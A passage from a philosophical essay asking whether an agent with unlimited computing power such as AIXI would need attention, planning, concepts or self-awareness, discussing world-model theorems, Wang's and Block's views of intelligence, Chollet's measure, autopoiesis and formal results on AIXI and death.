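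Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random moves in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But the probabilities the researchers recovered from the agents were close to the true ones on average, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goals' depth.

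A second theorem shows that the depth is essential. Suppose all of an agent's goals are to bring about some state on the next step. If pushing opens a door more often than pulling, the agent has to push, whether the chances are 30% and 10% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down the transition probabilities at all from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal. The model becomes necessary when goals extend over several steps, because the odds of each step then combine and the agent has to compare the results.

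None of this depends on how much the agent can compute, because the requirement is for information about the world. The theorem does not apply directly to AIXI, because AIXI has one fixed aim, reward, and may face worlds where mistakes are permanent. To apply the door example to AIXI, we would have to build an environment that presents the goal as an observation and rewards success. Once AIXI had learned what such observations mean and how the door behaves, we could infer the door's probability from its choices, as we can with the robot.

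### Hidden states and memory

The robot at the door sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but the bound is looser and the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite options always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. For $P = 0.5$ and depth 101, $P$ can be recovered from the choices of a flawless agent that may randomise to within about 0.11, instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model, so the agent need not be good at such elaborate goals.

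The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. After its first move, the optimal policy that Cifuentes constructs for the test goals acts at random until it has tried the relevant action often enough. The goals refer to the true states of the world, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals mentioned only observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, if every state looked the same, every policy would do equally well.

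Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this difficulty by stating the tests in terms of observations. Each test is a bet on whether certain observations will follow a certain series of actions. Nayebi also requires only low average regret across the tests, where regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that bets the wrong way a fraction $w$ of the time wins with probability $0.8 - 0.6w$, so its regret is $0.75w$. If its regret is at most 0.075, it bets the wrong way at most one time in ten. If the event has a 51% chance, the agent could bet the wrong way every time and have a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore requires correct predictions only when the odds are clearly uneven.

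Bets of this kind show only whether a probability is above or below one half, because an agent bets the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi recovers the probability by replacing the opposite bet with a lottery whose odds are known. If a perfect bettor prefers betting on the event to a 70% lottery, but prefers an 80% lottery to betting on the event, the event's chance is between 70% and 80%.

The most important result for the unlimited agent is Nayebi's proof that an agent whose memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets cannot have low regret on those bets. Suppose a robot has put a key in either the left drawer or the right one, and both are now shut, so its camera shows the same picture in either case. We offer it a bet on whether opening the left drawer will reveal the key, which has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other. A robot that remembers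 what it did wins 90% of its bets, but one that treats the two histories alike wins only half on average, however it bets, which is 44% below the best possible rate.

Memory in this sense is needed for the result, and for any agent. Even a lookup table needs it, because a table with one entry for each camera picture would give the same answer in both cases. But the agent's choices only need to depend on the right facts about the past. AIXI meets this requirement by keeping its whole history.

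Two further results are named after more specific structures. If the tests fall into separate blocks, such as one about drawers and another about doors, Nayebi shows that a low-regret agent must keep the distinctions that matter in each block, and calls this informational modularity. The guarantee is weaker for blocks that come up less often. With an average regret of 1% and odds of at least 80 to 20, the memory can wrongly merge histories in at most about 5% of cases for a block that makes up half of the tests, but in up to 27% for a block that makes up a tenth. Despite the name, the theorem does not require separate modules, because one undivided record of the whole history would satisfy it.

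Nayebi's other result is that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must end up with the same internal distinctions, apart from labels, provided that neither keeps any distinction the tests do not require. Limited storage gives an agent a reason to drop unneeded distinctions, but an agent with unlimited storage has no such reason. AIXI and humans could therefore differ in their internal distinctions even if both were excellent at the same tasks.

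Nayebi states that performing well on a set of tests cannot force an agent to make a distinction that none of the tests depends on. Suppose that two keys each open a lock half of the time. An agent could predict each key's success rate perfectly and still not know whether, when one key failed, the other would have worked. The keys may always fail together, or one may always work when the other fails. If the agent can try only one key on each occasion, it never has to know which is true. Similarly, whether success requires a self-model depends on whether any of the tasks require information about the agent itself.

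### The same model from a lookup table

The theorems about world models are about policies, so they apply to a lookup table as well as to an agent that calculates. A table of the robot's moves for every goal and history also switches at 3, so we can infer the same range for the door's probability. As in the left/right example, the table does not contain the probability that the observer infers.

The chief objection to the view that success demands inner structure is that the theorem of Richens and colleagues shows only that a world model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, not that one is present in the process that produces it. Richens and colleagues concede the premise of this objection. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, without claiming that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

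One reply is that the information must be in the table, since the observer did not supply it. This is a fair point, and it distinguishes the result from older theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which show that a consistent chooser acts as if it had certain beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one might fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Their method recovers the world's actual probabilities, which a table of random moves would not yield. Whoever filled in the table correctly must have had the information or been extraordinarily lucky.

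The reply doesn't show that the process is needed, however, because a table can encode learning too. AIXI's own table has separate entries for histories in which the door opened often and histories in which it seldom did. The history supplies the information about the door, and the table only converts it into an action. However much computing power it has, an agent that starts out ignorant can succeed only if its actions depend on the evidence, but it never has to hold an estimate of the door's probability.

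Another reply is to look inside the agent. Researchers who study trained neural networks search for internal activity that corresponds to states of the world, such as the position on a game board. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. If it does, that is evidence that the network uses what it represents, which studying its policy alone could not provide. But evidence about one network does not establish that every successful agent must have inner structure, as the view claims.

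A better argument applies to agents with limited memory. A world with two states and two actions has four state-action pairs, and so 16 sets of pairs that a sub-goal could name. These sets form 4,096 sequences of three, and since an either-or goal can combine any selection of sequences, there are at least $2^{4096}$ ways to write a goal of depth three, a number with more than 1,200 digits. No brain could store an answer to all of them, although a small table could cover the handful of goals used in the proof about the door. A limited agent that does well on the whole range must therefore produce its answers from something much smaller, and the obvious candidate is a compact model that it consults as goals arise. An unlimited agent could store the full table instead. The step from a model that an observer could recover to a model that the agent uses therefore depends on a limit on storage,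 although the view's conclusions were supposed to hold whatever an agent can compute or store.

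## The view that intelligence is coping with scarcity

If only a limited agent has reason to consult a compact model instead of an enormous table, we may not learn what intelligence is by studying an unlimited one. On this view, intelligence is a way of solving problems when one lacks the means to solve them outright. An unlimited agent such as AIXI may get better results than any of us, but it doesn't get them intelligently, so it isn't the ideal of intelligence.

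### "Insufficient" and "bounded"

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient for a problem when the system already knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and resources are sufficient when the system has enough time and memory to run that procedure. Long division meets both conditions for anyone who has learned it and has a few minutes. Wang calls solving such problems computation, and thinks intelligence is really needed only for problems that fail at least one of the conditions.

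Wang owes much to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality but finds "bounded" too weak a requirement. A pocket calculator has little memory and a slow processor, but it can do every sum it accepts, and it displays an error for the rest. Any system can cope with its bounds by rejecting hard tasks. Wang therefore requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, which it has to manage itself. In real time, new tasks can arrive before the old ones are finished, and an answer loses value as it is delayed. An open system has to deal with any task or information that its senses can register, even if it contradicts the system's beliefs or exceeds its skills. A nurse in an emergency department meets all three conditions. She can do only so much at once, patients arrive while she is treating others, and the next one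 may have something she has never seen.

For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and allocate limited resources. He judges whether behaviour is adaptive by the experience the system had, regardless of what happens afterwards. If a nurse gives the drug that worked in every similar case and this patient turns out to be allergic, her choice was still adaptive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly suggests that we may need to judge software agents' decisions relative to the information, time and resources they had.

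Wang's program, NARS, works on many tasks in parallel and gives each a share of its time according to priority, so it rarely follows one to its logical end. Wang says attention and forgetting both result from this sharing, without anyone having to program them separately. NARS may also answer the same question differently the second time, because its priorities and beliefs have changed.

### What becomes of AIXI

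AIXI is not finite, and it is never under time pressure, because its environment waits while it calculates. It does better on openness, because it accepts any percept in its fixed format and always has a hypothesis that fits its history, since some program prints any given finite sequence of percepts. It also starts ignorant and learns from experience. AIXI therefore fails Wang's definition only because its resources are sufficient.

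Wang links the two halves of his definition by claiming that a system needs to adapt only when it lacks both knowledge and resources. The left/right example counts against this. With a lifetime of ten cycles, AIXI tries going right and then uses the reward to choose its next action. It has unlimited computing power, so its only reason to adapt is that it lacks knowledge. After the trial only one program remains, so its knowledge is sufficient too, and from then on it merely computes, in Wang's sense.

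One of his objections to AIXI is that its actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is wrong, unless he means only that the program describing the environment stays the same. That program takes every action as input, so it can describe a world in which a door stays locked after the agent locks it.

Wang's better objection is that people don't usually call an agent intelligent for going through every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Suppose two people want the shortest route through twelve towns. One checks all 479,001,600 orders. The other notices that the towns lie around a lake and follows the shore. We would call the second person clever, even though both end up with the same route. But we admire the shortcut partly because someone who finds it will probably find others, including in cases where checking everything is hopeless. An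 agent that can always check everything would not show any greater ability by finding a shortcut.

### A reply for every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the method matters even if we leave scarcity aside. He criticises a refined version of Alan Turing's test. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The refined version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block speaks of a capacity so that people who are paralysed or only pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent. He uses "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than someone else.

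Block starts from the fact that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then store the list in a very simple machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

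The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence. But it only searches a list, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, no capacity for good behaviour is enough for intelligence, because how a system produces that behaviour also matters. The argument also applies to a robot that sees. If its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each one.

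Such lists quickly become too long to write down. A one-byte percept can take 256 values, so there are $256^{20} = 2^{160}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, possible histories of 20 percepts. The agent's own past actions don't add to the number, because the table determines them. Twenty bytes are just enough for the question "What is the weather?" Filling in the table at a trillion entries a second would take more than $10^{28}$ years. For an hour of conversation, Block assumes 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities for each, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and arrives at $10^{1500}$ strings.

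Block says it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine, because the refined test is supposed to define intelligence, and a single conceivable exception refutes a claim of that kind. The objection is even weaker when applied to the unlimited agent, because we have already granted it unlimited storage. We can't dismiss the table as too big and still take AIXI seriously. If anything, AIXI is even less feasible, since the table is at least finite.

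Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, proposed building the impossibility into the definition of intelligence. Sensible replies would then show intelligence only if the system averts an exponential explosion of search, in which every additional step multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Human brains may only postpone it, so the stricter condition might exclude us, while a cleverly compressed table might satisfy the looser one. AIXI fails the stricter condition because the number of futures it follows multiplies with every cycle, but it meets the looser one because its resources never run out.

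### Who wrote the table

A natural reply is that the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the table, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own intelligence from them.

Block allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely displaying that of its designers. AIXI seems to be such a machine. Hutter's formula contains nothing about doors or driving, and the agent works out how to deal with them from its own history. Someone could therefore agree with Block that the lookup table isn't intelligent and still call AIXI intelligent, which Wang's definition does not allow.

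The reply also doesn't save the idea that good results are enough for intelligence. Block notes that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although nobody wrote it. He attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to the extreme simplicity of its processing, but admits that he can't say what richer processing would have to include. We therefore can't conclude from his example whether an intelligent agent has to attend, plan, form concepts or represent itself. He also doubts that all intelligent behaviour comes from a single kind of process. If Martians traded and talked with us as equals, he says, we would be chauvinists to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

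*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Anyone who argues this must find something wrong with how the machine uses words, even though all its replies are sensible.

### Skill for a given amount of experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence. An intelligent system, in Chollet's sense, produces a "skill program", which responds to the situations that arise in a task such as chess or a video game. During training, the task scores these responses and returns feedback, which the system uses to write a better program. The final test involves only the finished program. Skill belongs to this program, while the system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its prior knowledge, its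 experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. Block's table would be a skill program, and his programmers would be the system that produced it. A table made by accident would still have skill, but no intelligence would have produced it.

Chollet takes prior knowledge and experience into account because developers could otherwise give a system any level of skill by supplying enough of either. An agent that notices that locks from the same maker share their first two digits learns more efficiently than one that doesn't. But if its designers had told it about the shared digits, they would deserve the credit.

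This definition treats data, but not computing, as scarce, because its central statement takes account of what a system knew and experienced but not how much it calculated. If two agents acquire the same skill from the same ten examples, they are equally intelligent, even if one calculates for a second and the other for a century. AIXI can therefore count as highly intelligent, although it is not obvious that it would rank first. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents and wants to measure intelligence on tasks that matter to humans. His proposed test presupposes what people seem to know from birth about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and space.

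AIXI starts without this knowledge, unless its reference machine gives short programs to worlds made of lasting objects, in which case the choice of machine would itself be a form of prior knowledge. Similarly, if an AIXI goes right at once because its reference machine favours the world where going right is rewarded, it has useful prior knowledge, but that doesn't make it more intelligent.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right to me, and it is enough to show that an agent with unlimited computing power can still be short of something that matters to intelligence.

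### Only agents that could exist

Some recent papers define intelligence so that it applies only to agents that could physically exist. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, rejects the idea of "universal intelligence" as an algorithm detached from reality. Any real agent has finite memory, a finite rate of computation and a finite channel to its surroundings, and an unbounded agent would need infinite energy and infinite size. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing into physical work towards its goals. This measure can't be applied to AIXI, whose definition includes no physical processing.

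Li treats these bounds together, but a narrow channel to the world is an informational limit, which faster computing doesn't remove. One of his main arguments, that detailed observations almost never repeat, also concerns information rather than computing speed. A camera with 100 black-or-white dots has $2^{100}$ possible pictures. If all were equally likely, an agent that took a billion pictures would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting the same one twice. Li concludes that an agent has to treat different pictures as equivalent before it can learn from repetition. If he is right, this holds however much memory or energy the agent has, because neither would make the pictures repeat.

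*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire and use internal structure that helps a system predict and control its world. Djordjevic illustrates this with agents that see two bits in each of eight episodes, where only the first bit determines the right action. One agent learns a rule that stores only that bit, while another memorises a table of all four combinations. Both learn to act correctly every time and have one useful bit of information, but Djordjevic assumes that the table takes three irreversible erasures per episode and the rule only two. Each erasure requires a minimum amount of energy, so the agent with the rule is 50% more efficient. Across 1,000 environments with up to four irrelevant bits, the rule also met the standard for success every time, compared with 54% for the table.

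Free computation would remove the first advantage, which depends entirely on the assumed number of erasures. The second would partly survive. One relevant and four irrelevant bits have only 32 combinations, so a table with 32 correct entries would work as well as the rule. But somebody would have to supply the entries for combinations the agent has never seen, which the rule already handles. The agent with the rule would therefore still use experience more efficiently, as in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

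Djordjevic describes long-range planning and self-modelling as amplifiers of intelligence, not as part of the minimum it requires. So even if intelligence has to be resource-bounded, it doesn't follow that either function is part of its definition.

### Judging from the outside

Measuring intelligence by results lets us compare agents without looking inside them. People judged one another's intelligence long before anyone knew what neurons do. Wang accepts in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that we usually judge intelligence from the outside, but his definition depends on more than we can observe that way. A slow computer that can't search a chess game to the end has to cope with scarcity, while a much faster one might find the same moves by exhaustive search. Under his definition, we would have to inspect the machines before we could call one intelligent and the other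 not.

The book also quotes Legg and Hutter's example that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to any measure that divides results by resources. It doesn't refute the requirement that resources be insufficient, since the rat and the human both meet it. But *A General Theory of Intelligence* also counts a system as more intelligent if, other things being equal, it uses its resources more efficiently, and the rat is a counterexample to that.

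In a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition of intelligence, which would bring it closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. Experts are a difficult case for Wang because a surgeon who has completely mastered an operation has sufficient knowledge and resources for it, so on his definition it no longer demands her intelligence. He accepts this kind of consequence for machines, and considers it fair that people often stop regarding a problem as a test of artificial intelligence once a computer has solved it.

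Wang points out that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. But a measure of results can also include time limits, by using environments that give less reward for late answers. Slow thinkers would then score badly without anyone having to examine how they think. AIXI would meet every deadline, so such a measure would test how well limited agents cope with scarcity without disqualifying an agent that doesn't face it.

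### Dropping the word

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which report how people use a word, from working definitions, which set a goal for research. He doesn't claim that Legg and Hutter's definition is wrong. He judges it as a working definition, using four standards adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires its exactness and simplicity but doubts its fruitfulness and its similarity to ordinary use. The disagreement is therefore largely about which research project should have the name "intelligence". If we called Legg and Hutter's ability "achieving" and Wang's "coping", both sides could agree that AIXI is superb at achieving and that the only limit it has to cope with is its lack of knowledge.

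Whether we call the unlimited agent intelligent doesn't settle whether it would need attention. If attention is the sharing out of scarce resources and intelligence is coping with scarcity, every intelligent agent might have to attend, but only because these definitions exclude any agent with no scarce resources to share out. An excluded agent could still do better than all the others without attention.

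Block's argument is harder to dismiss as a quarrel about words, because he appeals to the concept of intelligence we already have. We didn't need a new definition to see that the man copying the grandmasters' moves is no genius. Calling something intelligent also implies that it will keep behaving intelligently. After an hour of sensible replies we expect more, and a table built for one hour has none left. But a table that covers the agent's whole life would always meet that expectation, so even this practical difference would disappear.

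Another of Wang's claims does not depend on which systems we call intelligent. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. Whether it does depends on how the system is built. In Vul and colleagues' model, an agent that always decides from a single sample becomes no more accurate when it can think faster, while one that adjusts the number of samples to the time each one takes approaches the ideal as sampling gets faster. If human minds are more like the first agent, unlimited computing power would not make them anything like AIXI.

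## The view that intelligence is a way of staying alive

Wang's definition excludes AIXI because AIXI never runs short of time or memory. Some philosophers and biologists would exclude it because it doesn't have to do anything to survive. A bacterium that stops feeding and repairing itself soon falls apart, and they think that mind begins with this need for self-maintenance. On their view, only things that have to keep themselves going can be intelligent, however much computing power other things have.

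### Systems that make themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that living things share a kind of organisation they called autopoiesis, or self-production. The philosopher Evan Thompson lists three conditions for it in *Life and mind* (2004). The system must have a boundary, there must be a network of chemical reactions inside it, and that network must continually produce both itself and the boundary. A cell meets all three, because its reactions make its membrane and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together. A car factory does not, because it makes cars and depends on other firms to build and repair it.

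Self-production is too weak a condition for life. Chemists can make tiny bubbles that produce their own membrane and mend small tears in it, but as Thompson (2011) points out in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, these bubbles have no metabolism and can't adjust to their surroundings. He therefore adds a second condition, adaptivity, from Di Paolo (2005), *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An adaptive system monitors its self-production, registers whether conditions are getting better or worse, and changes what it does accordingly. Unlike a bubble, which is either intact or gone, it can detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and correct its course in time. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, describe such additions as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it.

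Thompson's standard example is swimming bacteria, which can detect about fifty chemicals. As they move, they sense whether the level of a nutrient such as sugar is rising or falling. They keep swimming in the same direction while it rises, and tumble at random when it falls until they find a direction in which it rises again. By repeating this, they can travel long distances towards better conditions.

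### How goals come in

Sugar is food only in relation to something with a metabolism that can use it, and Thompson builds his account of meaning on this relation. A system that produces itself is an individual, distinct from its surroundings. Because it has to keep producing itself, some things around it are good for it and others bad, and it can direct its behaviour towards the good ones. Thompson calls this sense-making and describes living as "sense-making in precarious conditions". The conditions are precarious because none of a cell's processes could continue without the others, and if the cell is broken open, its contents drift apart.

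Maturana and Varela originally called living things "purposeless systems". Varela changed his mind in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, and Thompson tries to reconcile the two positions. He argues that a description of self-production doesn't have to mention goals, but that goals arise in the relation between a working organism and its environment.

The hardest step to justify is from "this process keeps itself going" to "it is good for the organism that it does". A thermostat also corrects deviations, but its survival doesn't depend on the temperature it maintains. The bacterium's corrections do keep it in existence, but a sceptic could accept this difference and still say that only observers call the result good. Barrett finds Weber and Varela's paper ambiguous about the nature of value and thinks the later work on adaptivity doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Living systems* asks whether we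 should speak of purposes in organisms at all, since such language is usually out of place in science. *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity* (2024) argues that Thompson's school has to rely on phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, to count the simplest organisms as cognitive. If so, chemistry alone can't establish the argument, because it depends partly on what being alive is like for us.

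### What the four functions would be for

Thompson divides sense-making into openness to the environment, the positive or negative significance of what the organism encounters, and the direction it takes in response. This gives each of the four functions a purpose. Attention would pick out whatever affects the organism's survival, much as the bacterium responds to some fifty chemicals and ignores the rest. Concepts would group things by what they do for the organism. To a bacterium that feeds on both, sucrose and aspartate are the same kind of thing, even though one is a sugar and the other an amino acid.

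Planning would prepare an organism for needs it does not yet have. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Thompson follows here, thought that metabolism already points an organism towards the future, because the organism must constantly replace the matter it is made of and so always has a next need to meet. Self-awareness would develop from adaptivity, since an organism can't correct a drift towards breakdown unless it registers its own condition in some way.

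None of these purposes involves a shortage of computing power. If this is what the functions are for, an agent with unlimited computing power and a fragile body would have the same use for them, or at least for the behaviour they produce.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI seems to be the opposite of a bacterium. Its reward comes from outside, as part of the percept, and it would be equally skilled at pursuing rewards for finding food and rewards for burning it. Its formula cannot fail and does not depend on AIXI's actions to keep existing. A robot that runs on AIXI could break down, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own hardware does its thinking.

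Even so, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found something in AIXI's predictions that can represent death. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop after a while, or run forever without outputting another percept. No general method can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI can't leave them out, and the probabilities it assigns to its next percept can add up to less than one. It might expect a bright picture with probability 0.6, a dark one with probability 0.3, and nothing else. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

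A future with no percepts has no rewards either, so it adds nothing to AIXI's expected total reward. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 in every cycle. The 0 follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to choose it.

Suppose an agent knows its world and has ten cycles left. It can go left, which gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, or jump off a cliff, which kills it at once. Now we lower every reward by one, so going left gives −0.5.

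| | Go left for ten cycles | Jump at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | +5 | 0 |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death as missing probability | −5 | 0 |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death as a state whose reward is lowered too | −5 | −10 |

The agent stays away from the cliff with the original rewards and jumps with the lowered ones. Lowering all rewards by the same amount normally makes no difference, because every option loses the same total, as in the bottom row. But when death is modeled as missing probability, it has no reward to lower, so its value stays at 0 while the value of everything else falls below 0.

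Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids certain, immediate death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death as soon as it can. When rewards can be positive or negative, its choice depends on their expected total. For example, an agent that expects a reward of −0.5 in each of nine cycles and +5 in the tenth expects a total of +0.5, so it chooses to stay alive.

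### What survival teaches AIXI

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that look identical, but one has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle and the other never kills it. At first it estimates a 5% risk of dying in the next cycle. If it survives ten cycles, the dangerous world's weight falls to about 26% and the estimated risk to 2.6%. After fifty cycles the estimate is about 0.05%. If the world is the dangerous one, the risk is still 10%, and only about one agent in 200 survives the fifty cycles needed to reach that estimate.

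The calculation is correct, since surviving is evidence of safety. But AIXI can only receive evidence for the safe world, because the evidence for the dangerous world would be its own death, and it can't learn from that. Watching other robots being crushed wouldn't help, because those accidents can be equally likely in both worlds, which differ only in what happens to AIXI. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying shrinks towards zero along the path it takes, however dangerous the world is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because if it never goes near the cliff, it never gets the misleading evidence of having jumped and survived.

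These results support Thompson's contrast up to a point. Subtracting one from each reward reverses AIXI's attitude to its own survival without changing its knowledge or skill. A bacterium has no such number to change, since sugar is good for it because of what sugar does to the cell. But the results also show that an agent can be very good at avoiding death without any special concern for itself. AIXI avoids the cliff by the same calculation it uses to avoid small losses, and Martin and colleagues note that it doesn't need an explicit representation of death to do this.

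### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, criticises AIXI for lacking a body. He writes an agent's performance informally as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is a program, $f_2$ is the machine that interprets it, and $f_3$ is the world in which the agent acts, including its body. A program has no performance on its own, so we can't judge it without knowing which machine it runs on. Suppose a program prints "1" whenever its robot reaches the edge of a cliff. The robot survives if the machine turns "1" into a step back, but falls if the machine turns it into a step forward.

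Bennett calls the practice of treating software as separate from hardware "computational dualism". René Descartes held that an immaterial mind and a material body act on each other through the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett argues that AI researchers have replaced mind and body with software and hardware but kept the separation, even though software is just a configuration of hardware. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's finding that whether AIXI is optimal depends on the choice of reference machine.

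That evidence doesn't quite support the charge of dualism. The reference machine sets AIXI's starting weights, whereas the machine in the cliff example carries out the program's decisions. Both examples show that a claim about the best program is incomplete until someone specifies the machine. But once they have specified it, they can compare programs without dualism.

In Bennett's theory, mind, body and surroundings are parts of one system, and a task is a set of situations together with the responses that count as correct. Staying alive is one such task, and its correct responses are all the behaviours that keep an organism fit. To learn a task from a few examples, a system should choose the least specific rule that fits them. If someone has only seen people open a door by pushing it with their left hand, "push" is a better rule than "push with the left hand". Bennett argues that such rules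 are the most likely to work in new cases, provided that all tasks are equally likely. This assumption has the same role in his theory as the starting weights have in Hutter's.

Bennett derives an upper bound on intelligence from this, and says that no real system can reach it, because any system we can build can distinguish only finitely many things. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. But his argument gives no reason to think that an intelligent agent must be able to die, since any set of responses can count as correct in his theory, and an indestructible robot would also have a body.

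### Survival as one more reward

If survival is what matters, engineers can simply reward it. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) propose an artificial agent that keeps track of its needs alongside its sensations and actions, and learns from experience how to satisfy them. It would compare needs using a common measure they call survival energy, which is biological energy in an organism and electrical energy in a machine. Such a system might predict that it will need energy in a few hours and secure some before the need becomes urgent. Similarly, if AIXI received a reward of 1 for every cycle in which its battery was charged, it would seek chargers once it had learned what they do.

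Thompson's side can reply that the designers of such a machine decided that a charged battery is good. If they rewarded an empty battery instead, the machine would drain it just as skilfully, and nothing about the machine would make this a mistake. Swimming away from food is a mistake for a bacterium, whatever anyone else has decided.

This reply identifies a real difference in where the goals come from. But people sometimes knowingly give up their lives for a cause or for their children, and we don't usually conclude that the goal wasn't theirs or that they had stopped thinking. A goal can therefore belong to an agent even when pursuing it destroys the agent. To exclude AIXI, the reply needs the premise that an agent's goals must at least have grown out of a struggle to survive. That history makes no difference to how well the agent achieves them. The engineers are right about results, because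 an agent that gets reward for surviving can do whatever surviving requires.

### Surviving without concepts

Bacteria are the oldest living things and extremely good at staying alive, but they don't plan. When conditions get worse, they change direction at random. They respond to sugar without any general idea of food, and although their chemistry registers how they are doing, this hardly amounts to a self-model. If intelligence were the ability to stay alive, it would not require attention, planning, concepts or self-awareness in their human forms.

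Thompson has moved some way towards accepting this. In 2004 he equated sense-making with cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep an organism going. By 2011 he held that a single-celled organism makes sense of its world but is not cognitive, if cognition means being directed at objects that one can encounter from different sides and in different settings. He also thought in 2004 that single cells were probably not conscious, but in *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025) he asks whether there are plausible reasons to believe that every organism can feel. Even if bacteria do feel something, they don't plan.

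A defender can say that staying alive is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and that functions such as planning and concepts appear in organisms with more complicated lives. An animal that eats many kinds of food, avoids several predators and lives in a group has more use for concepts and foresight than a cell in sugar water. This is plausible, but it explains the functions by the variety of problems the organism faces rather than by its need to stay alive. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success across many environments also relies on variety, and it doesn't require the agent to be alive.

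### A mind that cannot die

One can also imagine an immortal being that proves theorems. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that a superintelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and he uses AIXI as a theoretical example. If he is right, an agent could reason extremely well while caring only about prime numbers. The AIXI example won't persuade someone who denies that AIXI has goals of its own, but they would have to explain what such an agent's reasoning lacks.

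Jonas's answer was that life can be known only by life, and that a purely intellectual mind would not recognise an organism even if it knew the position of every particle. Thompson agrees, because he thinks we understand what an organism is through the experience of having a living body ourselves. This gap in an unlimited agent's knowledge would be serious if it led to worse predictions, but a mind that knew where every particle was going would know that the bacterium was about to turn towards the sugar. It might lack our way of understanding why, which may well matter to what we mean by understanding, but that doesn't show that the agent would do worse at anything.

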